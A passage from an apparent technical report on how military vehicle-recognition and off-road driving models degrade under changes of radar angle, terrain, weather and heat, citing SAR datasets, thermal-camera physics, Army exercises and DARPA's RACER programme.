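Mountains or air defences in a new theatre could also force a crew to change the depression angle, which is the angle between the horizontal and the radar's line of sight. It is small for a distant, low-flying aircraft and large for one almost overhead. Changing the angle can reduce a model's accuracy even if the ground and the vehicles stay the same.

Shaya measured the effect with ATRNet-STAR images taken at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, training networks on every combination of one, two or three of these angles and testing each network on the angles left out of its training. Every network was trained on 230 images per vehicle type, so differences in accuracy came from the choice of angles, not the amount of data. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent with a 30-degree gap and 26 per cent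 with a 45-degree gap. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 per cent when tested at that same angle.

Training on more angles without adding images did not help. A network trained at 30 degrees was right on 71 per cent of images from 45 degrees. When images from 15 degrees replaced half of its training set, the score fell to 64 per cent, because they were less like the test images than the 30-degree images they replaced. Extra images from the wrong angle also appear to help little. Liu and colleagues trained a network similar to Shaya's at 15 degrees on nearly three times as many images, and it scored 21 per cent at 60 degrees, compared with 22 per cent for Shaya's.

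Geometry explains some of this. At depression angle θ on flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a radar shadow h/tan θ long, and layover shifts its top towards the radar by h × tan θ.

| Depression angle | Shadow of a vehicle 2 metres tall | Shift of its top through layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

Shaya found that models trained at any other angle transferred worst to 60 degrees, and suggests this is because shadow, layover and the strongest reflecting points all change fastest at steep angles. But shadow length changes most between 15 and 30 degrees. Layover changes most between 45 and 60 degrees, so it is the more likely explanation, although nobody has separated the two effects experimentally.

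Some changes to the radar reduce accuracy much less than others. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a network that scored 96 per cent under familiar conditions scored 88 per cent when the radar frequency changed, 83 per cent when the polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) changed, 43 per cent when the depression angle changed and 16.5 per cent when the scene changed. A force that sees accuracy fall in a new theatre should therefore check the flight geometry before attributing the fall to the terrain.

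### What carries over to military models

Shortcuts very probably affect military models too, since they form in the same way whether the vehicles are military or civilian. Networks trained on MSTAR's images of military vehicles clearly use the grass in the background. Operational footage may be worse, because an enemy in one war tends to use certain vehicles on certain ground, and training on that footage does not push a detector to separate the two.

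The percentages transfer much less well. The steepest falls come from ATRNet-STAR, which uses civilian vehicles and has only two training scenes in its scene-change test. Telling apart 40 vehicle types, including similar cars from different makers, is harder than telling a tank from a lorry. A model that only has to separate broad classes of vehicle, or that was trained on ten kinds of terrain, might lose far less.

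The best measured evidence on military vehicles shows a much smaller loss of accuracy than the collapse on ATRNet-STAR. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from the same laboratory, trained networks on three MSTAR vehicles at one grassland site and tested them on the same types at two others. A plain network was right 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. That is still a serious loss for a move from one grassland site to another. There are no comparable public images of the same military vehicles in jungle or in a city.

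Most of these experiments give the network a small image that already contains a vehicle and test only whether it identifies the type, whereas a fielded system must first find the vehicle, as Maven's detectors had to. Liu and colleagues did test six detectors on the scene change, and mAP fell from 0.84–0.96 in familiar scenes to 0.20–0.37 in new ones. Since a wrong vehicle type also lowers mAP, these scores don't show how many vehicles the detectors failed to find.

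Video contains colour and, at close range, fine detail that radar lacks, so a video detector has more features of both the vehicle and the background to learn from. The wildlife result shows that models trained on ordinary camera images can still rely on the background, but the size of this effect in drone video of military vehicles is unknown.

### Removing the background

The simplest remedy is to remove the background before the image reaches the network. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, masked all but a central square of each MSTAR image and found that two standard networks became more accurate as the square shrank. This is easy with MSTAR because the vehicles are centred and of similar size, but in the field nobody knows the size of an unidentified vehicle in advance.

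Software can instead try to trace the vehicle, for example by keeping only pixels that are much brighter than their surroundings. On the three vehicles at new grassland sites, this raised the plain network's accuracy from 69 to 85 per cent. At familiar sites it lowered accuracy by about 3 points, partly because it also deletes the shadow, which can show details of the vehicle's shape, such as the outline of a T-72's gun barrel.

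Tracing the target to remove the background can also sharply reduce accuracy. *IRASNet* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained networks on simulated radar images of ten military vehicles and tested them on real ones. A standard network given the whole image scored 93.8 per cent. When software first isolated the vehicle and its shadow, the score fell to 70.1 per cent, because settings that worked on the simulated images erased parts of the vehicle in the real ones. A new theatre could easily cause the same failure, since the contrast between vehicle and ground would change there too.

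Peng and colleagues change the training instead of the test images. For each training image, they make a copy in which noise or blank space replaces the ground. The network is trained to label both versions correctly, with an added penalty that grows with the difference between its internal responses to them. Only the ground differs between the versions, so the network can reduce the penalty only by responding less to it. After this training, the same six networks lost less than 5 points on unfamiliar real ground, instead of 48 to 73, and at most 1.3 points on the ordinary test. But three of the six still lost between 17 and 22 points when the ground became 3 decibels brighter, which reduced the contrast.

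Other methods suppress the background inside the network. During training, Jang's IRASNet learns from outlines of the vehicle and its shadow. It then estimates their position and reduces its response to everything else. Because nothing is cut from the image, a poor estimate weakens information without erasing it. On images of real vehicles pasted onto ground with trees, grass and buildings, IRASNet scored 93.4 per cent, while the standard network, which has no such protection, scored 87.7 per cent. The gain is useful but modest, and the standard network lost far less accuracy than Peng and colleagues measured in their tests. That smaller loss may be due to the training data, because simulated images with added noise give a network less chance to memorise the grass at a real site.

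Li and colleagues' method, HDANet, combines several of these ideas. It learns a soft mask over the vehicle, adds noise and small rotations to the training images, and trains the network to respond the same way to different versions of the same vehicle. It scored 94.8 per cent at the new grassland sites, against 69 per cent for the plain network, and on MSTAR the problem looks almost solved.

HDANet scored 33.6 per cent on ATRNet-STAR's scene change, down from 89 per cent in familiar scenes. This was the best result among the ten networks Liu and colleagues tested, but it was only about 3 points above Shaya's result from blanking everything outside a square. A better mask might add a few more points, but it can't restore reflections that a building has blocked or separate a lorry from a tree whose image overlaps it.

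## Weather, heat and cold

The radar experiments left out most weather effects because radar works at night and through cloud. Drone video comes mainly from ordinary and thermal cameras, and a change in the weather can alter how a stationary vehicle appears in both. Weather can also drain a drone's battery or overheat its computer, but these problems do not depend on what a model learned in training.

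### How a thermal camera separates a vehicle from the ground

A thermal camera needs no daylight, because it records the infrared radiation that objects give off. A surface at absolute temperature T emits energy

E = εσT⁴

where σ is a constant and ε, the emissivity, is a number between 0 and 1 for how efficiently the surface radiates. The camera measures only E, so it cannot tell a cool surface from a warm one that radiates poorly. *Atmospheric Effects on Electro-optics*, a course for US military weather forecasters, gives the example of a surface at 27°C with an emissivity of 0.76, which looks as if it were at 7°C. Some sands and metal sheds look cold even on the hottest summer days, partly because they reflect the cold sky. Thermal contrast is the difference between the apparent temperatures of the target and its background.

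A parked vehicle and the ground around it warm and cool at different rates. A vehicle that is warmer than the ground by day and cooler by night must match the ground's temperature twice a day, and it fades from the thermal image at those times. Forecasters call this thermal crossover, and the course places it just after dawn and near sunset. A vehicle with a hot engine normally stands out all day, but on a very hot day desert sand or asphalt can reach the vehicle's temperature and stay there all afternoon. The desert, where American developers gathered much of their early video, can therefore be one of the worst places to use a thermal camera.

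Felton, Gurton and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of the Inversion Periods for Polarimetric and Conventional Long-wave IR*, measured crossover on two military vehicles at an arsenal in New Jersey. They took a thermal image every ten minutes for three days in May, from half a kilometre away. On the second day, one vehicle lost its contrast with the grass at 07:00, 10:00 and 23:00, and with the trees at 08:00 and 21:00. Sunrise was at about 05:00 and sunset at about 20:00, so some of these crossovers came hours later than the course's rule of thumb suggests. Each crossover typically affected contrast for up to two hours. Light rain later brought every surface to much the same apparent temperature, and on the last morning fog erased all contrast for more than two and a half hours.

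The same camera also measured the polarisation of the infrared light, which depends on a surface's shape and roughness. Vehicles stayed visible in these images through most crossovers, although clouds or a truck parked nearby could weaken the effect. This method failed in the fog too.

At crossover, the sensor fails. The camera records no contrast between a vehicle and its background, so an analyst looking at the same frame would not see the vehicle either. In the hours before and after crossover, the model can fail instead. A parked vehicle that looks bright against dark grass in the afternoon may look dark against bright grass before dawn. An analyst would recognise both, but a detector trained only on afternoon video might miss the second. Training on more footage from before dawn would probably fix that error, but no amount of footage would help at crossover.

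### What the air removes

Air absorbs and scatters some of the signal on its way to the camera. If each kilometre passes a share τ of the signal, a temperature difference C₀ at the target shrinks over x kilometres to

C(x) = C₀ × τˣ

Suppose a vehicle is 4 degrees warmer than the ground and the camera needs an apparent difference of at least 1 degree.

| Signal passed by each kilometre | Difference left at 3 km | Distance at which 1 degree is left |
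|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.9 degrees | 13.2 km |
| 60% | 0.9 degrees | 2.7 km |

In the clearer air, the camera could detect the vehicle from almost five times as far away. The 90 per cent is a round number from the forecasters' course and the 60 per cent was chosen to illustrate much wetter air, so neither was measured in a particular desert or jungle. But *Sensor performance and atmospheric effects using NvThermIP/NV-IPM and PcModWin/MODTRAN models* used computer models to show that actual conditions at several US sites significantly change the probability of detecting a target.

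Moisture in the air causes most of the weather-related degradation in thermal images. Thermal cameras work in two bands, roughly 3–5 and 8–14 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs relatively little, but very humid air still blocks part of the signal. The loss depends on the total amount of vapour, and hot air can hold far more of it than cold air. Dry dust has little effect on a thermal camera, but when relative humidity passes about 90 per cent, haze droplets can grow large enough to reduce contrast as much as fog does. Above a certain humidity, cameras in the shorter band outperform those in the longer one, so a force moving to the tropics might gain more from a different camera than from a retrained model.

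Weather also changes temperatures within the scene. Rain and snow bring a parked vehicle and the ground to nearly the same temperature, but a vehicle with a hot engine then stands out against an unusually even background. As the ground dries in patches or the snow melts, warm and cool spots appear that a detector could mistake for targets. Wind also reduces contrast by cooling vehicles. The cooling increases greatly between 4 and 8 knots but only slightly between 20 and 50.

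### Thermal detectors across hours and seasons

*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection* (2026) gives the clearest recent figure for the effect of thermal crossover. In its test, on images of flying drones that people had marked for various difficulties, a standard detector scored 0.377 on targets in crossover and 0.653 on the rest. This was the largest gap for any of the marked conditions. The detector had trained on images from the same collection, so the loss did not come from a move to a new theatre. Crossover may also coincide with other difficulties, such as small targets or cluttered backgrounds, and the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

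Seasonal differences can be just as large. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) describes tests of landmine detectors that combine colour and thermal images from a drone. Their mean mAP was between 0.47 and 0.51 at three times of day in January, but between 0.29 and 0.36 in May, with the lowest score at noon. For plastic anti-tank mines, the easiest type to find, mAP at noon fell from 0.76 in January to 0.51 in May. Stronger sun or taller grass may have made the mines harder to see in May, so the lower scores do not prove poor transfer. Even so, a buyer who saw only the January results would have expected much better performance in May than the detectors achieved.

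Neither test covers military vehicles. *YOLOatr* (2025), on thermal target recognition for defence, attributes the lack of large labelled infrared collections of military objects to confidentiality. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts within and between public collections of infrared drone images, which differ in time of day, weather, place and camera all at once. Climate is therefore only one possible reason for a detector to do badly on a new collection.

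People are even harder to detect by their heat. In *Environmental Sensitivity of Thermal Intrusion Detection*, Arlowe and Dykhuizen describe work at Sandia National Laboratories on detecting intruders automatically. Heating by the sun could be a hundred times greater than a person's own thermal radiation.

### Snow, dust, rain and haze in ordinary cameras

Ordinary cameras record reflected light, so how clearly a vehicle shows up depends on how differently it and the ground reflect light. Rain can change this contrast within minutes because it darkens sand and soil and makes dull paint shinier. Deep snow may cover both the vehicle and the ground and leave almost no contrast, but a vehicle with no snow on it stands out more than it would on grass. Maven's detectors still struggled with tanks in snow in Ukraine, and where the sky was clear, the model is a more likely cause than the camera.

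Haze reduces contrast because its droplets scatter some of the vehicle's light out of the camera's view and scatter sunlight into it, making the whole picture paler. Fog and cloud degrade the image more because their droplets are much larger, and a cloud between the camera and the target blocks the view completely. Dust from explosions and smoke from burning vehicles can come and go too quickly to forecast.

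Longer wavelengths get through bad weather better but show less detail. A force can switch from an ordinary camera to a thermal one, or to radar, but it then needs a model trained on that kind of image.

### Detectors trained in one kind of weather

In real footage, the weather usually changes along with the place, the light and the objects. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), supported by DARPA and the US Army, avoided this in *Multiple Distribution Shift* by using a simulator. Their dataset, MDS-A, shows a simulated city from directly above, with boxes around pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. They made six training sets of 1,000 images each. One had no weather effects, and each of the others had one effect at high intensity (dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow). They trained a detector of the same design on each set, then tested all six detectors on three sets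 of images that mixed several kinds of weather, often at high intensity.

The scores below are F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high.

| Training weather | Same weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
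| Falling leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

All six detectors did about equally well in the weather they were trained on, so an ordinary held-out test would have given no reason to avoid the clear-weather detector. In mixed weather, it did much worse than the others. Some of that drop must come from the images themselves, since heavy fog and snow together can hide an object from anyone. But on the first mixed set, most of the drop came from the detector's training, because its score fell by 0.37 and the best of the other detectors scored 0.26 higher on the same images.

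On the first two mixed sets, detectors trained on different kinds of bad weather had similar scores. One likely reason is that Ngu and colleagues included low levels of the other effects in each bad-weather training set. Those detectors may have trained on a little of every effect, while the clear-weather detector trained on none. If so, developers could protect a desert-trained detector fairly easily by adding a modest variety of degraded images to its training data, even without footage of the exact weather it will face. However, no detector scored above 0.32 on the second mixed set, which is a reason not to rely on this approach.

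The team also tried rules that discard doubtful detections, such as a pedestrian whose box overlaps a vehicle's. On the second mixed set, the rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 0.16 to 0.54 but lowered its recall from 0.14 to 0.13.

Like most simulated data, MDS-A simplifies real conditions. It applies adjustable weather effects to one city, whereas real snow also changes the ground, the light and what people do outdoors. Its results are good evidence that training only on clear images is risky, but they can't reliably predict how much performance a military detector would lose in a particular blizzard.

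### Overheated drones at Fort Irwin

The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6 from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. About 10,000 people tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The 4th Infantry Division fought a mock enemy while using a prototype command network. Shortly before the exercise, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry told Breaking Defense (2026) that the temperature had reached 106°F (41°C). Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* cites The Telegraph for a peak of 50.5°C, which is so high that it may have been measured in direct sun.

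DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* gives the fullest account of the drones and draws on interviews with soldiers. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett flew Anduril's Bolt-M, a small attack drone, and said it overheated if he kept it in the air too long while searching for targets. Anduril had given soldiers a "cheat sheet" for when this happened. The company lists a range of more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown less than half that distance.

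Soldiers shared the airspace with other aircraft and had short windows for flying, so they chose more flights over shorter distances. The distances they flew therefore don't measure the drone's maximum range. Heat or hills cut some missions short. Desert ridges interrupted the radio link, and scouts flying another drone, the Neros Archer, sometimes had to carry its antenna uphill to reconnect, even though this could expose their position. Strong wind and competing radio signals also limited range. At least one drone, the Perimeter 8, a larger hybrid-electric machine with water cooling, coped with the heat and worked by day and by night.

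Anduril acknowledged the overheating and said it was speeding up changes to the Bolt-M's procedures, software and cooling. A soldier had a different complaint about Teledyne's Rogue 1, reporting a set-up time of up to ten minutes and a 30-second delay. Teledyne's spokesman called the delay "suspect", asked what had gone wrong in that soldier's set-up, and said the company had very little time to train the operators. The Army had kept contractors out of the training area, so they could not check on the spot whether a fault lay with the drone or the user. Neros did not respond to DefenseScoop.

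Other electronics also had problems. 凤凰网's *美军沙漠演习暴露AI装备脆弱* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes overheated servers and drained batteries that would not recharge. Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026) reports that some Starlink satellite terminals overheated and passed less data until soldiers draped wet T-shirts over the antennas. Army officials liked the fix because it was much cheaper than buying hardened equipment. Brigadier General Shane Taylor said the Army should look for such measures before it "quadruple[d] the cost".

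These equipment limits are not evidence that a model generalised poorly. The soldiers identified targets mostly by watching the video, and the accounts give no recall or precision for any detector. The drones also overheated in a desert, the terrain that American training data covers best, and even a model well suited to the Mojave would have been useless on a drone that had to land.

### Tropical and Arctic exercises

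Exercise Balikatan 2026 took American soldiers to the Philippines, where Maven's detectors had once scored 30 per cent or lower. The problems soldiers reported this time were again mechanical. *US Army tests fresh drones, 3D printers at 'Balikatan' drill* (Arthur, 2026) describes a mock battle that Colonel Adisa King's brigade fought in jungle at 97°F (36°C). King told Arthur that drones can overheat, that batteries are hard to recharge and that jungle is often too thick for first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset. Thick vegetation would also hide targets from any drone above it, so a detector could miss a vehicle there even if it made no error on anything visible. One drone did hit its target, an enemy bunker.

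Testing in one hot place may not reveal problems in another. A senior sergeant in the same division said drones tested elsewhere "did not last" in Hawaii's hot, salty air, according to Briefly's *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*.

Cold mainly weakens batteries. During an exercise in Alaska in early 2026, many drones could fly for ten minutes or less at full throttle below −20°F (−29°C), according to Breaking Defense's *Frozen tablets and downed drones* (2026). Tablets often cracked near −40°. Heated chargers and insulated batteries helped, but the division did not have enough of them. Flight time varied greatly between drone models. A technician said the Vector AI could fly for up to three hours at −20 to −30°F. He or she also said soldiers had yet to find a small drone that could fly consistently in more than light rain or dry snow. Military Times' *After Ukraine,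 FPV drones could take on Arctic warfare* (2026) reports that Norwegian soldiers and US Marines also named power as a main difficulty at the Cold Response exercise in Norway.

Counter-drone systems fared better in the cold at Fort Greely in Alaska, where troops tested them against a single drone and a swarm of about six. At least one sensor detected every drone, Lieutenant General Robert Davis said in CBS News' *Military exercises in Alaska and Greenland test forces*. The cold did not harm the systems, he said, because most of the equipment does not need batteries. Cold weather may therefore be less of an obstacle for a model on a mains-powered tower than for the same model on a small drone.

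### How heat can change a model's output

Heat can slow a model and change the images it receives, though it does not alter what the model has learned. Many processors slow down when they get too hot, to prevent damage. Suppose a drone flying at 30 metres a second carries a detector that normally processes 30 frames a second. The drone travels 1 metre between results. If heat cuts the rate to 10 frames a second, each result is as accurate as before but arrives later, and the drone travels 3 metres between results. Tracking software may then lose a vehicle that turns or passes behind a tree.

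Satellite terminals can have similar heat protection. Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026) explains that some current Starlink models spend less time transmitting above a set temperature and shut down only if they get hotter still, though nobody has said which model the Army used. If the detector runs on a distant server, a slower link may force the drone to compress its video more heavily, which removes the fine detail that distinguishes a tank from a lorry, and if the link fails, the detector receives no video.

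Heat also makes camera images noisier. In an ordinary camera chip, a small unwanted current flows even in darkness, and it roughly doubles with every 6 to 8 degrees of warming. It appears as speckle, especially in dim scenes. The readings of an uncooled thermal camera can drift as its housing warms. Training a model on examples of these images may help, as with other degraded images.

The accounts from Fort Irwin do not measure any of these effects. An evaluator could separate them by saving the video from a hot flight and playing it back through the same model on a cool computer. If the model then detects the objects it missed in flight, the processor caused the misses; otherwise, the cause is in the images or the model.

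## Driving across unfamiliar ground

A driving model trained on one kind of terrain can misjudge another, as a detector can. But the vehicle drives over the ground it has judged, so it can compare its prediction with what happened. Researchers have used this feedback to build models that adapt to new ground in under a minute. The measured results come from research vehicles on short courses. RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme, held its first experiment in 2022 at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert, but DARPA has not published how often its vehicles needed help on longer courses.

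### From camera and laser data to a path

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built driving software called X-Racer for RACER. JPL's vehicle is a modified Polaris buggy with four cameras and three lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software first assigns each image pixel to a class, such as grass or water, and attaches those classes to the lidar points. It combines successive scans into a three-dimensional map, then applies hand-tuned rules to produce a traversability map, a view from above in which each cell has a risk from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

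A planner then compares possible paths across the map. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, score a path τ as

f(τ) = Σ [C(x) + K₁ · 1(v > S(x))] + K₂ · ‖x_T − x_G‖

where the sum runs over the points x on the path. C(x) is the cost of the ground there, and S(x) is its speed limit. The term 1(v > S(x)) equals 1 if the vehicle would exceed that limit and 0 otherwise, and K₁ is so large that no such path can win. The last term is the distance left to the goal when the path ends, and K₂ sets how much rough ground the vehicle will accept to get closer. The lowest score wins, so if the map overstates the cost of a meadow, the vehicle takes a detour, and if it understates the cost of a rock, the vehicle may hit it.

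X-Racer needs half a second to turn sensor data into a map, and in that time a vehicle moving at 12 metres a second travels 6 metres. In *RoadRunner M&M*, Patel, Frey and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the map directly in a tenth of a second, out to 100 metres. They labelled camera images of distant objects, such as trees, using the close-range maps X-Racer made once the vehicle had driven up to those objects.

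Patel and colleagues trained the network on data from dry grassland and hills at one ranch near Paso Robles, in central California. They then ran it, without retraining, on recordings from a desert, a beach, a canyon and a dense forest. It generally placed risks plausibly, but it sometimes assigned none to small Joshua trees in the Mojave, and in the canyon it treated an overhead bridge as high, dangerous ground. The researchers selected these examples and did not score the network's performance at the new sites. On unseen parts of the home ranch, the network's recall for hazardous cells within 50 metres was only 0.27. That figure understates its performance, because it often marked a tree in slightly the wrong place, but it shows that the task is hard even on familiar ground.

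### Grass, water, mud and ditches

Tall grass reflects laser pulses, so a rule that uses only shape will treat it as a solid obstacle, which Triest and colleagues call a well-known failure. Treating all vegetation as soft causes the opposite error, in which a solid obstacle is mistaken for something the vehicle can drive through. *Few-shot Semantic Learning for Robust Multi-Biome 3D Semantic Mapping in Off-Road Environments* (Atha, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a desert drive on which a bush hid a rock. The map showed the rock as dry vegetation until the vehicle was close enough for its cameras to see it.

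Water reflects laser pulses away from the sensor, which leaves a hole in the map. Software that fills the hole from the surrounding ground will show a flat, dry surface. Atha and colleagues, also at JPL, instead use the cameras to recognise the water and fit a level plane to it, which gives the height of the surface but not the depth of the water.

Mud and sand can have the same colour and flat shape, yet wheels may grip one and sink into the other. Neither a camera nor a lidar measures grip. Published scores can also hide this problem. In one test, Atha and colleagues counted asphalt, mud and concrete as a single class, "ground".

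A ditch is hard to see because its near edge hides the bottom. A sensor at height h and distance d from that edge can see only the top w × h/d of the far wall of a ditch w metres wide. If the sensor is 2 metres up and the ditch is 1 metre wide, it can see 10 centimetres of the wall from 20 metres away and 2 centimetres from 100 metres, and grass may cover even that. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) puts the usual safe speed for crossing a ditch at 1–3 metres a second, compared with a normal driving speed of 7–10. A driver who is travelling at 10 metres a second and spots the ditch from 20 metres has two seconds to slow down.

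Driving slowly is not always safer, because a vehicle can get stuck in a narrow ditch that it could have jumped. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, therefore replace the fixed cost of each patch of ground with a function of speed v:

T(v) = A exp(−(v − μ)² / 2σ²)

A is the highest cost, μ is the speed at which it occurs, and σ is how gradually the cost falls at other speeds. The network predicts all three from the shape of the ground, after training on repeated runs over the same obstacles at different speeds. In the researchers' tests, using these predictions cut detours by 75 per cent. A map learned on one vehicle can still be wrong for another, because a light buggy and a 12-ton tracked vehicle need different cost estimates for the same ditch. Changing the vehicle can therefore cause a concept shift even when the terrain stays the same.

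### What ten local images can do

Atha and colleagues, funded in part by DARPA, measured how much performance a model lost in a new place and how much of that loss a few new labels recovered. They trained the model to classify pixels, using 496 images, nearly all from the Mojave and from grassland and dry scrub in California, and tested it on two public collections of off-road images, Yamaha and Rellis. The score for each class is the number of pixels that both the model and the human labelers assign to it, as a percentage of the number that either assigns to it.

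| Test collection | Local images added | Grass | Obstacles | Water | Mean of six classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaha | 0 | 40.3 | 33.0 | 22.0 | 52.9 |
| Yamaha | 10 | 55.4 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 62.2 |
| Yamaha | 50 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 32.3 | 66.6 |
| Rellis | 0 | 69.5 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 55.5 |
| Rellis | 10 | 73.2 | 59.9 | 17.5 | 63.0 |
| Rellis | 50 | 78.4 | 57.5 | 37.7 | 66.7 |

Water was the worst class in both places. The original training images mostly showed water in streams, creeks and flooded ground, while the test images mostly showed puddles. The obstacle class improved most on Yamaha, which has signs, fences and buildings that were rare in the training data. A model trained on only the 50 local images scored about 60 on each collection, higher than one trained on only the 496 images from elsewhere. Training on both sets gave the highest scores.

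Atha and colleagues used only ten images, which they chose because the model had handled them badly. They labelled only the parts they were sure of, which also made the work quick. They report using this method to train improved models for new terrain on the same day. They left snow out of their data.

### RACER from the Mojave to Texas

RACER is the closest thing to a public military test of how driving software transfers. DARPA gave every team the same vehicle, sensors and computers, and moved the experiments between regions. Carnegie Mellon University, JPL and the University of Washington took part in the first phase. Even the first experiment was a change of terrain for Carnegie Mellon. According to NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022), the team had developed its software in a Pittsburgh car park, rugged parts of western Pennsylvania and an off-road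 park in Ohio.

That experiment took place at Fort Irwin in March and April 2022. DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) reports that the main difficulty was recognising and avoiding obstacles at speed, since some could wreck a vehicle and others would barely damage it. In September the teams moved to Camp Roberts in central California, where they also faced steeper hills, slippery surfaces and more difficult ditches.

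The RACER teams returned to Fort Irwin in March 2023 and ran the vehicles with nobody on board for the first time. DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) reports that they covered a total of 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph. DARPA had hoped for about 11 mph in this phase, with no more than one human intervention every 2 kilometres. RACER's programme manager, Stuart Young, told the defence electronics association AFCEA that the vehicles should eventually be at least as fast as an M1 Abrams tank, which he estimated averages about 17 mph.

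The best test of transfer took place in Texas in late 2023. The two remaining teams had never driven in the training areas or seen sensor data from them, and DARPA allowed no practice before the official runs. The ground had dense and varied vegetation, partly hidden ditches and creek crossings. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the vehicles drove more than 150 miles with no one on board and performed equally well at night.

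| Experiment | Runs | Distance | Top speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Irwin, spring 2022 | More than 40 | About 2 miles each | Just under 20 mph | Not given |
| Camp Roberts, September 2022 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Fort Irwin, March 2023 | More than 55 | 246 miles in all | About 25 mph | "Reduced", no figure |
| Texas, late 2023 | More than 30 | Over 150 miles in all | 30 mph | Not given |

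These figures show that the software could cover long distances on new ground, but not how much worse it performed there. The teams improved their software between experiments, so a higher top speed in Texas doesn't rule out a large loss from the change of terrain. A vehicle can also reach 30 mph on an open stretch and still need human help at every creek. Interventions per mile, measured on arrival and again after a few days, would show much of the effect of new terrain, especially as DARPA let the teams adapt their software on site.

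Later announcements give even less detail. JPL (2024) announced speed and distance records from the fifth experiment, at Fort Cavazos in Texas, but did not give the figures. In October 2025, at the same base, by then called Fort Hood again, Army engineers paired a 12-ton tracked RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a lane through a minefield. The demonstration showed that the software could work on a much heavier vehicle in a useful military task, and Young said it proved how the technology could change the way soldiers are protected. However, DARPA did not report speeds, failures or the number of attempts, and the programme had already driven on that base.

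The eighth and final experiment was again at Fort Irwin. Inside GNSS's *DARPA's RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*, which relies on DARPA's account, describes it as a check of the vehicles' perception software and of rapid retraining. Young says that retraining a model for new terrain used to take weeks and now takes a day. This is believable because Atha and colleagues also reported same-day retraining. But DARPA has not said how much new data the team used or how the vehicles performed before and after retraining. RACER had also used Fort Irwin since 2022, which makes it a poor place to test adaptation to unfamiliar ground.

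RACER has published no results from jungle, swamp or deep snow. The closest result for snow comes from Triest and colleagues, who tested their system on a 1.4-kilometre winter course with fairly heavy snow cover. The most cautious version of the system needed one intervention and had no collisions. But its training data covered all four seasons and included other parts of the same site, so the drive did not test transfer to a new climate. They say the system needs testing in more kinds of terrain.

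### Learning from jolts

Even ten local images need somebody to label them. Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024), in *SALON*, built a system in which the vehicle labels most of its own data as it drives. The Army Research Laboratory funded the work, which used a civilian all-terrain vehicle. SALON works in a loop:

1. A vision foundation model converts each camera image into numbers that describe how every patch looks. Lidar data place those descriptions on a map seen from above.
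2. When a wheel crosses a patch, motion sensors and suspension sensors record how much the vehicle shakes, and the software converts this into a roughness score.
3. The software stores the patch's appearance, the vehicle's speed and the roughness together as one training example.
4. A statistical method, Gaussian process regression, predicts the roughness of the ground ahead from stored examples that look similar. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
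5. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the drive produces more examples.

Other systems use wheel slip instead of jolts. If the wheels turn far enough to move the vehicle 2 metres but it moves only 1, the software can mark that ground as poor. A vehicle could use this to learn to distinguish surfaces that look similar but grip differently, provided the foundation model can detect some visual difference between them.

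SALON's memory has a limited size, and deleting the oldest examples would make the model forget the desert after an hour in a forest. SALON instead deletes examples of the terrain and speed it has the most of. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) treats the same problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, as one of the main obstacles to learning during use.

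Uncertainty affects the route as well. For a predicted roughness μ with uncertainty v, the planner uses

R = μ + v · φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, and the operator sets α higher for more caution. At α = 0.8 the formula adds about 1.4v. Two patches with a predicted roughness of 0.3 would then count as 0.37 if v is 0.05 and 0.58 if v is 0.2, so the vehicle prefers the one it knows better. Triest and colleagues' winter course shows why this matters. Their training data contained no traffic cones, and a version that used average costs planned a path straight through some. A version that allowed for uncertainty drove around them.

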